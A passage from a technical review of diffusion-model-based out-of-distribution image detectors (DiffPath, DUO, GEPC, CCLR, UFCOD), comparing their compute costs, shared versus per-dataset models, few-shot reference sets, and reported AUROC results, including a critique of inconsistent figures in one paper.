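| CCLR, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 300, 400, 600, 1,100, 2,100 | 0.964, 0.958, 0.955, 0.960, 0.947 |

On average, DiffPath does almost as well with five steps as with ten, but the number of steps can greatly change its results on individual dataset pairs. Going from 5 to 50 steps lowered its AUROC on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 from 0.955 to 0.853 but raised it on SVHN vs CelebA from 0.940 to 0.996. Heng and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

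GEPC uses more passes by adding noise levels, which changes what the detector measures. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, its AUROC fell steadily from 0.871 with 8 passes to 0.758 with 32. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, adding a second noise level raised AUROC from 0.933 to 0.999. The CCLR uses more passes when a lower threshold requires more repeats, so its results reflect the choice of threshold more than the amount of computation.

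Repeating a measurement with fresh noise is a cleaner test, because it only makes the same score more precise. For DUO, three draws instead of one nearly tripled the number of passes and raised the average by 0.001. Javid and colleagues conclude that the scores vary mainly because the images differ, and averaging over noise can't remove that variation. Adding random directions helped a little more, but going from 197 to 293 passes raised the average by only 0.004, and changing the random seed moves it by about 0.005. With a single noise level for sensitivity, DUO would need only 69 passes, and its average was 0.890.

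### One model for each dataset or one for all

DUO, EigenScore, LMD, DDPM-OOD and MSMA all need a diffusion model trained on the ID data. Javid and colleagues describe DUO as training-free because it adds no training of its own, but they list the need for an ID-trained model as a limitation when data are scarce or training is expensive. Flow detectors also need a new model for each ID set. The likelihood ratio needs two models, and WAIC needs an ensemble.

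DiffPath, SCOPED and GEPC can use the same diffusion model for every ID set, but they still have to process ID images to find out which values are normal. DiffPath runs every training image through the network, which takes 500,000 passes for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images at ten steps each. Training a diffusion model takes much more computation. Goodier and Campbell trained the fairly small model they used for the CCLR on each image 100 times. For CIFAR-10, that means five million forward passes, each followed by a backward pass to update the network.

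DUO's preparation is also substantial, even though it uses only 500 ID images. To choose a layer, DUO measures sensitivity for each image and four altered versions of it, at five noise levels, with 64 passes per measurement. That comes to 800,000 passes if each pass records all the candidate layers at once. At DUO's measured speed, this would take about 20 minutes on an A100, and it is needed only once per model.

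Training a separate model for each ID set doesn't always improve accuracy. Heng and colleagues tested DiffPath with models trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. Using each ID set's own model would give an average of 0.905 over twelve tasks, compared with 0.931 for the shared CelebA model. The whole loss comes from one task, CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, where the CIFAR-10 model scores 0.484 and the CelebA model 0.897. Over the other eleven tasks, separate models would average slightly higher, at 0.943 compared with 0.934.

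A shared model therefore saves the most compute when someone needs detectors for many kinds of data. A detector for a single long-running application is trained only once, so the compute needed to score each image eventually matters more.

### Using only a hundred ID images

*Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, May 2026) introduces UFCOD, a few-shot method designed to avoid both retraining and the need for a large ID dataset. It uses a single diffusion model, trained on CelebA, and about 100 unlabelled ID images for each new task.

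UFCOD adds noise to an image at a series of levels and computes two numbers from the predicted noise:

$$f_1 = \sum_t \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2, \qquad f_2 = \sum_t \|\epsilon_\theta(x_{t+1},t+1)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$$

The first measures the size of the predictions and the second how much they change between levels. Both resemble DiffPath's statistics, but UFCOD adds noise to the original image at each level, so its passes don't have to run in sequence. Each reference image becomes a point $f_i$ with two coordinates, and a new image with coordinates $f$ gets the score

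$$s(f) = -T\log\sum_i \exp\!\big(-\|f-f_i\|/T\big),$$

with $T = 0.5$. This is a smoothed version of the distance to the nearest reference image. Describing each image with only two numbers is what makes 100 examples plausible, since far fewer points are needed to cover a flat region than a space with thousands of dimensions.

The second number, $f_2$, may add less than intended because the paper describes drawing new noise at every level. A network that predicts this noise well will give unrelated predictions at neighbouring levels, so $f_2$ would mostly measure the difference between random draws. Using the same noise at every level would avoid this.

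UFCOD's reported average over twelve tasks is 0.937, compared with 0.931 for DiffPath. UFCOD scores 0.547 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, so it doesn't solve near shifts. The comparison with the other baselines is unfair because the main table uses versions trained on CIFAR-10 even when SVHN or CelebA is the in-distribution set. MSMA, for example, averages 0.483 in that table and 0.945 in the DiffPath paper.

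The paper also reports inconsistent results. Its main table gives 0.951 for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.973 for the reverse, while the discussion gives 0.881 and 0.904. On the eight far tasks used in earlier comparisons, the table's figures average 0.981, about level with DUO. With the two lower figures, the average falls to 0.964, slightly below the best published result for DoSE.

Li and colleagues estimate that UFCOD is about 500 times more sample-efficient than methods that use a full training set. Three things weaken this claim:

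- The diffusion model itself was trained on CelebA's roughly 163,000 faces. The saving applies only to the images collected for each new task.
- CelebA is the ID set in four of the twelve tasks, so the model had already trained on that kind of image. UFCOD averages 0.996 on those four and 0.908 on the other eight.
- UFCOD picks its reference images to represent the ID data as fully as possible, which requires a larger collection to pick from. Someone who has only 100 images must use them all. The closest test is a random selection, which lowered the average from 0.878 to 0.868 in an experiment with CIFAR-10 and SVHN as ID sets.

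The loss from random selection is small, so the approach still looks promising for far shifts. A hundred images are less adequate for setting a threshold. A threshold set to flag 5 percent of 100 held-out ID images could easily have a true false-alarm rate between 1 and 9 percent. With 5,000 images, the rate would usually be within 1 percentage point of the 5 percent target. AUROC doesn't reflect this uncertainty because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold.
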